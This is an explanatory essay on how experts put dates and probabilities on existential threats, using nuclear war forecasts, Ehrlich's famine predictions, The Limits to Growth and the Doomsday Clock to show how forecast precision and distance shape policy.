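# How experts date existential threats, and what vague dates do to policy

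## What it means to put a time on a catastrophe

An existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Speakers often use the phrase more loosely, for a danger to one civilization or country. Anyone who warns of such a threat eventually has to say something about when it might come, and the time until then is the threat's horizon. A government needs some idea of the horizon to decide what to build and how soon to pay for it. But experts state horizons in very different ways, and one who names the year 2045 may be making a strong claim or almost no claim at all.

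### Nuclear war, timed in six ways

Nuclear war is a convenient example because people have predicted its timing in all the usual forms, the simplest of which is a calendar date. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018) cites this as one of many failed predictions that count against the pessimists.

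Giving the probability of a catastrophe within a set period is more guarded than predicting its date. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 specialists how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima. The specialists' median answer was 5%. The median among 41 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, was 1%.

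An annual probability gives the chance that an event happens in any one year, rather than by an end date. Hellman and Cerf (2021) disagree in *An existential discussion* about whether such a number helps. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who turned to nuclear risk in the 1980s, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at roughly 1% a year. He thinks 10% is too high after some sixty years without one, and 0.1% too low given the crises on record, so he settles on the order of magnitude between them, from 0.3% to 3%. Vinton Cerf, who co-invented the internet's basic protocols, replies that mathematics confuses many people and that anyone can twist an estimate to fit a conclusion.

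A full distribution spreads the probability over every possible arrival time. Its median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and its tails are the unlikely dates at either end. Forecasters often give only a few points on the distribution. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results Williams and colleagues reprint, the median forecast among twelve specialists was a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100.

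A deadline for action is the last moment at which people can still prevent the harm. The philosopher Bertrand Russell came close to setting one in 1951. He wrote that before the century was out, the world would see the end of human life, a collapse into barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. Two of these outcomes are catastrophes, so Russell was in effect giving the world until 2000 to unify or face one of them.

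The last category is symbols and "when, not if" statements. The Doomsday Clock has stood at 85 seconds to midnight since January 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the Clock as a metaphor in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), and its seconds do not convert into years. In 2003, former US defense secretary Robert McNamara said that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations", but he gave no date.

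### Which of these could turn out wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must run the risk of being false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as a claim that runs no such risk, because failing to find one here doesn't rule out one somewhere else. McNamara's sentence works in the same way. A year without a catastrophe doesn't rule out one the next year, so events could prove the sentence right but never wrong. The Clock is even safer from refutation, because no observation could contradict its setting of 85 seconds.

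Snow's prediction could be tested, and it failed because the 1960s passed without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident. Russell's also failed, although he had qualified it with "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". Most deadlines are harder to check than Russell's because they don't state when the harm would follow. If the date passes without action and nothing happens, the speaker can say the harm is already on its way. If governments act in time, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

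A forecast of 5% before 2045 is consistent with either outcome, because a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. An annual probability is no easier to test. Hellman has compared each year of the nuclear age to a coin toss, and when he wrote, the coin had come up tails, meaning no nuclear war, sixty-six times in a row. If the true chance of war were 10% a year, a run of sixty-six years without one would happen about once in a thousand tries. At 1% a year it would happen about half the time, and at 0.1% more than nine times in ten. The record is therefore strong evidence against 10% but does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, which is the range that matters for policy.

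Observers can test a large set of forecasts for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should occur. This test requires stated probabilities, but when Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead, he found that few included one. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they gave each forecast a 50% chance and badly if they gave each 90%, so nobody can judge their record without those probabilities. Calibration is also easy to achieve on trivial questions. A person who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated.

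The Brier score is a stricter measure. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. For many forecasts, one averages the scores. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, which makes a useful benchmark. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* warns that Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1.

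The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare catastrophes. If 2045 arrives without a nuclear catastrophe, the specialists' 5% will score 0.0025 and the superforecasters' 1% will score 0.0001, so both will look very good. If the catastrophe happens, they will score about 0.90 and 0.98, and both will look very bad. Either way, the scores hardly reflect the fivefold disagreement between the two groups, though it ought to matter a good deal to anyone setting a budget.

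### Dating the harm, or dating something that comes before it

Many forecasts with a clear date predict an earlier step, one that must come before the catastrophe or that makes it more likely, rather than the catastrophe itself. In climate policy, that step is usually the world crossing a certain temperature. In artificial intelligence, it is machines reaching a certain capability. An "AI timeline" forecasts when they will reach it, but not whether or when harm would occur.

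In 1945, American officials and journalists tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have the bomb. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, in the magazine Asterisk, recounts their guesses, which ran from two years to twenty years to never. President Truman announced the first Soviet test four years later, in September 1949. A Soviet bomb was a precondition for the war people feared, but that war has not come in the 77 years since.

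*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, draws on a 1990s survey that asked experts separately about which countries would openly declare a tested nuclear weapon and about nuclear war itself. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median specialist saw a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030, and thought that this would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by half, which would take a 5% risk to about 7.5%. Reading the 25% as the chance of catastrophe would overstate the risk more than threefold.

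### Distant and vague

A distant horizon is far off, however precisely it is stated. A vague horizon has no date, or has a range so wide or wording so loose that events could hardly prove it wrong. Distance and vagueness often occur together, which makes it easy to blame one for the effects of the other, but each also occurs alone. The two vague examples below, a 1982 warning by the essayist Jonathan Schell and a judgment by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, both come from Mueller's collection.

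| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Snow, 1960: several nuclear weapons will go off within ten years | Schell, 1982: humanity will "soon" choose between extinction and abolishing nuclear weapons |
| Distant | Specialists in the 2022 tournament: 8% chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Kahn: the world is "most unlikely" to live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades |

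Some claims fit neither row. In April 2025, World Health Organization head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus called the next pandemic an "epidemiological certainty" that might come in 20 years or tomorrow, according to NDTV's *"Could Happen Tomorrow": WHO Chief Says Next Pandemic Inevitable* (2025). That time frame is vague but not distant.

A forecast can also give an exact date but describe the event vaguely. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. That could mean one universal vaccine or several common vaccines that reach most people, and whether the forecast was right depends on which is meant. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against the measured figure, which was about 370. Tetlock and colleagues say that any forecasting question should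 pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what the words mean. Even Snow's prediction does not clearly pass, because governments were setting off nuclear weapons in tests throughout the 1960s.

Psychologists have tested whether people are less willing to act against a catastrophe when its date is distant or vague. In theory, distance and vagueness have quite different effects, which can be calculated.

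### How a small yearly risk adds up

An annual probability and a probability within a window are two ways of writing the same thing, provided that the risk is steady. If the chance of the event in one year is p, the chance of a quiet year is 1 − p, and the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Whatever remains is the cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at least once:

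P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A constant 1% annual risk of war compounds to 9.6% over 10 years, 22.2% over 25, 39.5% over 50 and 63.4% over 100. Tetlock and colleagues describe two mistaken shortcuts. Adding the annual risks makes war certain within a century, while averaging them leaves the risk for the whole century at 1%. Studies find that people usually underestimate the cumulative risk.

The formula makes estimates over different periods comparable. Hellman's 1% a year comes to about 19% between 2024 and 2045. The specialists put the risk over that period at 5%, or roughly a quarter of a percent a year. Hellman's annual estimate is therefore about four times as high, even though it covers a narrower event, since a war could kill 10 million people without being full-scale. The tournament's 8% by 2100 is about 0.11% a year. If that rate held forever, the median date of the catastrophe would be more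 than 600 years away.

The formula for turning a yearly risk into a cumulative probability is valid only if the yearly risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others. Neither is likely over a century of changing governments, weapons and treaties. Hellman acknowledges this and extrapolates his figure for only several decades. The claim that a catastrophe is a matter of "when, not if" also depends mostly on the assumption of constant risk. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the cumulative probability levels off at about 18%. A catastrophe is certain to happen eventually only if people never push the yearly risk down towards zero.

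### How distance shrinks a loss

Governments that compare present costs with future benefits normally discount the benefits, dividing them by (1 + r) for each year of delay, where r is the discount rate. At 3%, a loss of 1 trillion dollars is worth about 744 billion today if it occurs in 10 years, 228 billion if it occurs in 50 and 52 billion if it occurs in 100. At that rate, spending 60 billion now to prevent a certain trillion-dollar loss in 100 years would not be worthwhile. At 1%, the same loss is worth 370 billion today, so the choice of rate can determine whether prevention is worth funding.

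Economists defend discounting on the grounds that later generations will probably be richer, so a dollar will mean less to them, and that people prefer good things sooner. Critics, many of them philosophers, tend to accept the first argument but reject the second. They argue that a death in 2126 is as bad as a death next year and that the unborn have no say in the rate. The usual reply is that a rate near zero would require the living to give up almost anything for the far larger number of people who come later. The argument from wealth is weak for an existential threat, because a catastrophe that ends economic growth leaves nobody richer.

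Uncertainty about the date reduces this shrinkage. The trillion-dollar loss is worth 228 billion dollars today if it falls in 50 years. If it is equally likely to fall in 10 years or in 90, the average date is the same, but the loss is worth about 407 billion, because it shrinks much less in the early case.

### Lead time and the early tail

The lead time of a protective measure is the number of years it needs before it works. A planner has to know the chance that the threat will arrive within that time, and the median date does not show this.

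Suppose a defense needs 15 years and the median forecast puts the threat 30 years away. Suppose also that the arrival time follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The threat is then as likely to arrive within 15 years as after 60. If sigma is the standard deviation of the bell curve, 15 years lies 0.69 ÷ sigma standard deviations below the middle, since ln(15/30) is about −0.69.

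With a sigma of 0.2, the forecaster is fairly sure of the date, and there is an 80% chance that the threat arrives between about 23 and 39 years from now. Arrival within 15 years, before the defense is ready, would be almost three and a half standard deviations early and has a probability of about 0.03%. With a sigma of 1.0, the 80% range runs from about 8 to 108 years. The median is the same, but the probability that the threat arrives before the defense is ready is now about 24%.

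Moving the median out to 60 years while keeping the wide spread lowers the chance only to about 8%, which is still some three hundred times the risk from the well-dated threat half as far away. A vague forecast is therefore a poor reason to wait, though people who want to wait tend to cite vagueness.

A deadline based on the median leaves a 50% chance that the threat arrives before the defense is ready, whatever the spread. Subtracting the 15-year lead time from the 30-year median gives year 15 as the latest start, and a government that starts then will not have its defense until year 30.

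## Forecasts of famine and collapse since 1968

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for studying butterflies, forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The paperback sold more than 2 million copies, and The Conversation counts over twenty appearances by Ehrlich on *The Tonight Show*, then the leading late-night programme on American television. Ehrlich feared that mankind would "breed itself into oblivion", but the event he dated was famine in poor countries, which fell well short of an existential catastrophe. The date was close enough that the forecast could be checked within fifteen years.

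### How Ehrlich reached his dates

By Ehrlich's figures, the world's population had once taken about a thousand years to double, then 200, then 80, and by 1968 was on course to double in 37. Food output in poor countries had kept pace with population until about 1958, then fallen behind. In 1966, after a run of farming disasters, food per person fell 2% worldwide, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich projected both trends forward. He attributed the better harvest of 1967 largely to good weather, and thought it too early to judge the new wheat and rice varieties just reaching farmers.

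In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich was more certain in some places than in others. In the prologue he wrote without qualification that famines would come in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Later he wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would arrive "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's", and he advised planning on that basis. He also sketched three scenarios full of wars and plagues, giving a year for each event, and called them "just possibilities, not predictions". In the scenario he presented as cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve.

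The scientist Raymond Ewell said that India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980. Ehrlich quoted him with approval, and critics often attribute the words to Ehrlich. Ehrlich himself said he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected India to feed itself by 1971, "if ever". He cut that line from the 1971 edition.

### What happened instead

Ehrlich had written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The rate instead fell from about 13 deaths per thousand people a year around 1970 to about 10 in the late 1980s. Famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and other countries in the 1970s, but estimates put their combined toll at a few million deaths, roughly a hundredth of what he forecast. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, a total that covers four decades and includes chronic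 malnutrition as well as famine. If the 3.5 million starvation deaths a year that he cited for 1968 had continued unchanged, they would have totaled 140 million over forty years.

Rising crop yields were the main reason the forecast famines did not happen. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short-stemmed wheat in Mexico that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could use far more fertilizer. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The world grain harvest doubled between the early 1960s and the end of the century, when more than 800 million people still went short of food because they could not afford it or grow it.

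Trade and aid mattered too, since a country with a bad harvest could often buy grain or be given it. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines are largely political failures, and that democracies with a free press have almost never had a long one. Families were also getting smaller. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, the year Ehrlich's book came out, and has since fallen by about half. Both of the trends he projected therefore changed at about the time he wrote.

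### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought shortages raise prices, and high prices lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to name any raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), they staked $1,000, $200 on each metal, on whether inflation-adjusted prices would be higher in September 1990 than in September 1980.

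All five metals in the Simon–Ehrlich bet became cheaper after inflation, although the world's population grew by more than 800 million. Human Progress's *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, which takes Simon's side, puts the average fall at 36%. Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, about 36% of the original $1,000 stake once it was adjusted for inflation to about $1,600 in 1990 money.

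Whether Simon was right or lucky depends on how the same bet would have turned out in other decades. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed it from every starting year since 1900. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year periods, and the one he actually bet on was among the fifteen worst for him. But the 98 periods overlap heavily and contain only about ten separate decades. In an earlier count of separate decades, Simon won five out of ten, and he also won over the century as a whole. The choice of goods matters as well. In Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Simon also wins the 1980s and the 1990s with a basket of 42 commodities, but China's industrial boom pushes prices up after 2000.

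Hannah Ritchie of Oxford University found that the prices of the five metals have changed little over the past century (reported in Marketplace, 2025). When a price rises and falls without a trend, the winner of a ten-year bet on it depends mostly on when the bet starts and ends. In *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, Lawn (2010) also doubts that the bet measured the right thing, arguing that prices show how scarce a resource is compared with others, not how much of it is left. Neither point supports the famine forecast, which did not depend on metal prices.

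After losing an earlier bet with Simon, Ehrlich joined the climatologist Stephen Schneider in 1995 to offer Simon fifteen new bets, on measures including ocean fish catches, firewood per person and the gap between rich and poor. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, in *Care to Wager Again?* (2021), worked out who would have won. According to Bet On It's summary of their results in *Truth Serum*, Simon would have won one bet and his opponents eleven in the first decade, with three too uncertain to call. Each side proposed measures that suited it, so both could have been right about what they chose to measure.

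### *The Limits to Growth*

Four years after Ehrlich's book, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a far more cautious forecast of collapse, *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, officials and industrialists. Their computer model, World3, simulates population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

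In the model, people invest part of what industry produces in more industry, so output grows exponentially, as does population. As the best deposits run out, each tonne of minerals takes more capital to extract, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Once machines wear out faster than new investment replaces them, industry shrinks. Farms depend on industry for fertilizer and equipment, so food output falls next and the death rate rises. Because each effect lags behind its cause, growth continues past the level the planet can support, and the decline that follows is steep.

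The "standard run" in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) assumes no great change in how people behave. In it, output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century and population falls some time later. In a run with double the stock of resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. Only runs that stop the growth of both population and industry reach a lasting balance.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) cautioned that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year. The graphs had no numbers on their vertical axes, and their time axis was deliberately rough. The written forecast was also distant, vague and conditional: if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years.

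Many readers took the book as a set of dates anyway, mainly because of a table showing how long known reserves of various minerals would last. If reserves would last s years at current use, and use grows at a rate r, they last

T = ln(rs + 1) ÷ r

years. For oil, s was 31 and r was 3.9%, which gives 20 years. Critics later mocked this as a forecast that oil would run out in 1992. But the table also showed the result for reserves five times as large, which was 50 years. The point of the arithmetic was that under steady growth in use, five times as much oil buys only 30 more years.

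In 1973, researchers at the University of Sussex raised a more serious objection. They found that the collapse disappeared from the model if technology for finding resources and controlling pollution kept improving by a steady percentage each year. The dispute is therefore over whether such improvement can continue for a century. World3 cannot settle that, because its users choose the rate of improvement.

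Several researchers have since compared the runs with data. In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run better than the runs with rapid technical progress or deliberate stabilization. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that two other runs matched most closely. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes very fast technical progress and ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit data up to recent years. Their version still overshoots and collapses, with the turning points within about a decade, though some peaks come later and higher than in the 1972 model.

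These results are weaker support than they seem. Most of the runs show similar growth until about 2020, so a good fit to past data is little help in telling which future is coming. Researchers also have to use stand-ins for some variables, such as carbon dioxide for pollution in general. And a model's date for the peak can keep moving as researchers refit it to new data. The next fifteen years will be a much better test. If industrial output and food per person are still rising in 2040, the standard run will have failed, whether or not it was meant as a prediction.

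### Forty-eight expired apocalypses

Other forecasts of catastrophe have failed as Ehrlich's did. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collects 79 forecasts of climate-caused catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and none of those had come true. Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and those made after 2000 put it 21 years ahead. If the forecasters had all been predicting the same date, the gap should have shrunk as that date approached. A span of about twenty years may keep recurring because it is long enough to be hard to check and short enough to worry people who are alive now.

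The record of 0 out of 48 is less damning than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record a success if the worst forecasts had come true. As Rode and Fischbeck say, apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". Any forecasts that were deadlines for action may not have failed at all, since the harm could still follow.

If all 48 were genuine forecasts of events people could have survived and recorded, were independent of one another, and each had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them would miss is below 1%. If each had a 2% chance, it is more than a third. Like the run of years without nuclear war, the record is therefore strong evidence against confident forecasters but hardly any against those who meant a small chance. Many of the forecasts drew on the same science, so they were not independent, and the evidence against confident forecasters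 is weaker than this calculation would make it.

No complete register of apocalyptic forecasts exists, and the ones that got attention are easier to find. Of the 79 forecasts in Rode and Fischbeck's collection, 43% made no mention of uncertainty. They also found that forecasts which did mention it had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists. Cautious forecasts are probably missing from the collection more often than bold ones, so the true share of unhedged forecasts is likely below 43%. But the public sees roughly the forecasts that a search engine returns, so the warnings people remember, and later watch fail, come disproportionately from forecasters who claimed to be certain.

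### Crying wolf, and warnings that defeat themselves

Rode and Fischbeck worry that people will ignore the next warning after repeated failed forecasts. They advise scientists to make smaller forecasts over shorter periods, so that the public can learn how far to trust them. The worry is plausible, but the best direct evidence on it comes from weather warnings, where false alarms are common enough to study.

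About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in places where false alarms had been more frequent. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Ten years later JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. The residents had little idea of their county's real false-alarm rate, and the rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter.

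In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers decided whether to treat roads against ice. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate modestly made little difference. Adding a probability to the forecast helped more. All three studies concern warnings that people hear many times a year about a danger hours away. Nobody has run a similar test on warnings of global collapse, which come from different people over decades.

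There is clearer evidence that opponents use failed forecasts, and people who never believed a forecast may be the most likely to remember that it failed. Kiel and colleagues note that opinion writers who oppose environmental regulation often cite the Simon–Ehrlich bet, and that some treat it as proof that scarcity is not a problem.

Forecasters commonly reply that a warning can prompt the action that prevents the disaster, as the Ehrlichs said of their own work. This is sometimes true, and in the case of the ozone layer each step from warning to recovery can be traced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the layer. Governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, and scientists have since measured chlorine levels falling and the layer beginning to recover.

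Ehrlich cannot fairly claim that his warning averted the famines he forecast. India bought Borlaug's seed two years before *The Population Bomb* appeared, after drought and food shortages had already alarmed its government, and Ehrlich had written that no crash program could prevent the deaths. The same defence is fairer for *The Limits to Growth*, which forecast collapse only if growth continued unchanged, but almost any change of course would then excuse the forecast.

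### What governments did with the warnings

Fear of famine led to some useful programmes. Donors set up an international network of crop research centres in 1971, which spread the new wheat and rice and went on to breed other crops. In the United States, President Nixon sent Congress a message on population growth in 1969, and the next year Congress began funding family planning for poorer women. Ehrlich's book was one influence among many, and officials had worried about food and population for years before it came out.

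The same fear helped justify coercion. Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He supported cutting off food aid to countries he considered beyond saving, including India. Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a campaign of compulsory sterilization in India. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, Indian officials sterilized more than 8 million people in a single year, many under threat of losing wages, housing or rations.

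Sources disagree about how much of this traces back to Ehrlich. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* says *The Population Bomb* set off "a wave of repression around the world". *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026) makes the milder claim that his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. India's campaign had other sources. The country had run an official birth control program since 1951, as Ehrlich noted, and foreign governments and lenders were pressing it to do more.

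The link from *The Limits to Growth* to China is easier to follow. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the one-child policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who met European researchers in 1978 and took up the kind of population modelling that the Club of Rome had popularised. His team projected that China could have more than 4 billion people within a century if families did not shrink. The government introduced the policy in 1980, when Chinese women were already having fewer than half as many children as in the late 1960s, and kept it until the end of 2015.

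Ehrlich had considered that he might be wrong. In his last chapter he compared acting on his forecast to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safest to believe in God because a mistaken believer loses nothing. If the famines never came, he wrote, "people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts". He left out the people a government might forcibly sterilize to prevent a famine that was not coming.

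## Nuclear war: the Doomsday Clock and probability estimates

In June 1947, twenty years before Ehrlich put dates on famine, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. Scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb had founded the Bulletin in 1945, and the clock let them warn of nuclear war without dating it. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a physicist from the bomb project, later said she chose seven minutes because it looked good.

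### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

For a quarter of a century Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, decided more or less alone when to move the Clock's hands. After he died in 1973 the job went to a committee, now called the Science and Security Board, whose members specialize in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies. They set the Clock every year after consulting a separate Board of Sponsors, which according to the Bulletin includes eight Nobel laureates. They decide by discussing whether humanity is safer than it was a year earlier and than it was in the Clock's earlier decades, without using a formula.

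| Year | Minutes or seconds to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet nuclear test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning most nuclear tests |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Breakdown of US–Soviet talks |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and a treaty cutting strategic weapons |
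| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's first test, and climate change |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | North Korea's progress on missiles and warheads |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Collapse of arms treaties, and climate change |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Too little progress on any of the threats |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry among the major powers |

Since 1991 the hands have moved away from midnight only once, by a minute in 2010. The latest move, on 27 January 2026, set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. The board cited three conflicts of 2025 that involved nuclear-armed countries: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran. It also cited record carbon dioxide levels, the use of AI by armed forces, and "mirror life", meaning artificial bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which might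 evade the natural defenses of people, animals and plants. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) page still shows 85 seconds, and Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) gives January 2027 for the next announcement.

### Why the Clock is not a forecast

Midnight on the Doomsday Clock can stand for a nuclear war, a ruined climate or an engineered plague, so the Clock, unlike a forecast, does not refer to a single event. Its settings also do not correspond to a number of years or a probability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that its founders wanted to convey threats to humanity and the planet, and calls the Clock an indicator of the world's vulnerability. Rabinowitch said more bluntly that the aim was to preserve civilization "by scaring men into rationality".

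Rabinowitch also thought the Clock should follow lasting changes in the danger and ignore passing crises. The hands therefore stayed at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers probably came closer to war than at any other time. The psychologist Steven Pinker mocked this in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), calling the Clock a publicity stunt and pointing out that, according to its hands, the world was safer in 1962 than in the much calmer 2007.

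This is partly because the board added climate change in 2007, and later biology and AI. Its members argue that these dangers worsen one another, as when a hotter climate leads to more conflict. But because the Clock gives one time for all threats combined, nobody can tell how much of its move from 17 minutes to 85 seconds before midnight reflects the risk of nuclear war. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads today, down from about 70,000 in 1986, when the Clock stood further from midnight. The philosopher Anders Sandberg has objected that grouping many threats together can paralyze people, who would do better with smaller problems they can solve.

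The change to seconds in 2020 created another difficulty. The board has since moved the hands by 20 seconds, then 10, then one, then four, and it is hard to say what became exactly one second worse in 2025. The steps have shrunk because the scale has little room left. The Clock stood at 17 minutes, or 1,020 seconds, to midnight in 1991, and it now stands at 85 seconds, one-twelfth of that distance. If a crisis as bad as the one in 1962 broke out next year, the board could move the hands forward by at most 85 seconds.

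### Snow's ten years

Unlike the Doomsday Clock, C. P. Snow's warning gave a deadline and a level of confidence. He made it in December 1960, in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The warning was conditional, though people usually quote it as a flat prediction. Snow said governments could accept limits on nuclear weapons, starting with a test ban, or let the arms race run. If they let it run, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off". He called this outcome a "certainty". Limits carried a risk, which he thought a sane man would choose over the certainty.

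Snow's condition was partly met in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Yet the Soviet stockpile still grew about sevenfold during the 1960s, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years. The arms race went much as Snow had feared, but nobody used a bomb. The treaty is a partial excuse for his failed forecast, but he had claimed certainty, which left no room for excuses.

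Later specialists made less certain forecasts. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was "more likely than not" if policy stayed on its current path. The next year Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world. Their median estimate, as Williams and colleagues report, was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. Neither attack happened. That counts mildly against Allison's forecast and hardly at all against that of Lugar's specialists, who thought a decade without an attack was four times as likely as one with an attack.

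The longer record, 77 years without a nuclear war since the first Soviet test, is much stronger evidence against a high annual risk than against a low one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the annual risk is equally likely to be 10%, 1% or 0.1%, which averages 3.7%. After those 77 years, Bayes' rule leaves almost no weight on 10%, a third on 1% and two-thirds on 0.1%. The average falls about ninefold, to 0.4%. But the result depends on the starting figures. If 0.01% had also been on the list, the average would have ended at about 0.24%.

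### Building an annual rate from close calls

Analysts cannot estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war between nuclear powers from past cases, as insurers do with house fires, because no such war has happened. The bombing of Japan in 1945 is a poor guide because Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They instead break the path to war into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities.

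Hellman did this in 2008 for one path, a crisis like the one over Cuba:

1. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year.
2. One of the three did start one, which gives 2% a year.
3. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%.
4. He put the chance that one use grows into full-scale war at between 10% and 50% as well.

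Multiplying the low figures gives 0.02% a year, and multiplying the high figures gives 0.5%. Hellman's overall estimate of about 1% is higher because it covers every path to war, and it is based on a looser argument.

Estimates for the first two steps rest partly on past events, although analysts can disagree about which events to count. The last two are guesses, and informed people guess very differently. President Kennedy later put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, sat in the same meetings and thought it was closer to one in a hundred. Using Kennedy's figure instead of Bundy's raises the final estimate more than thirtyfold.

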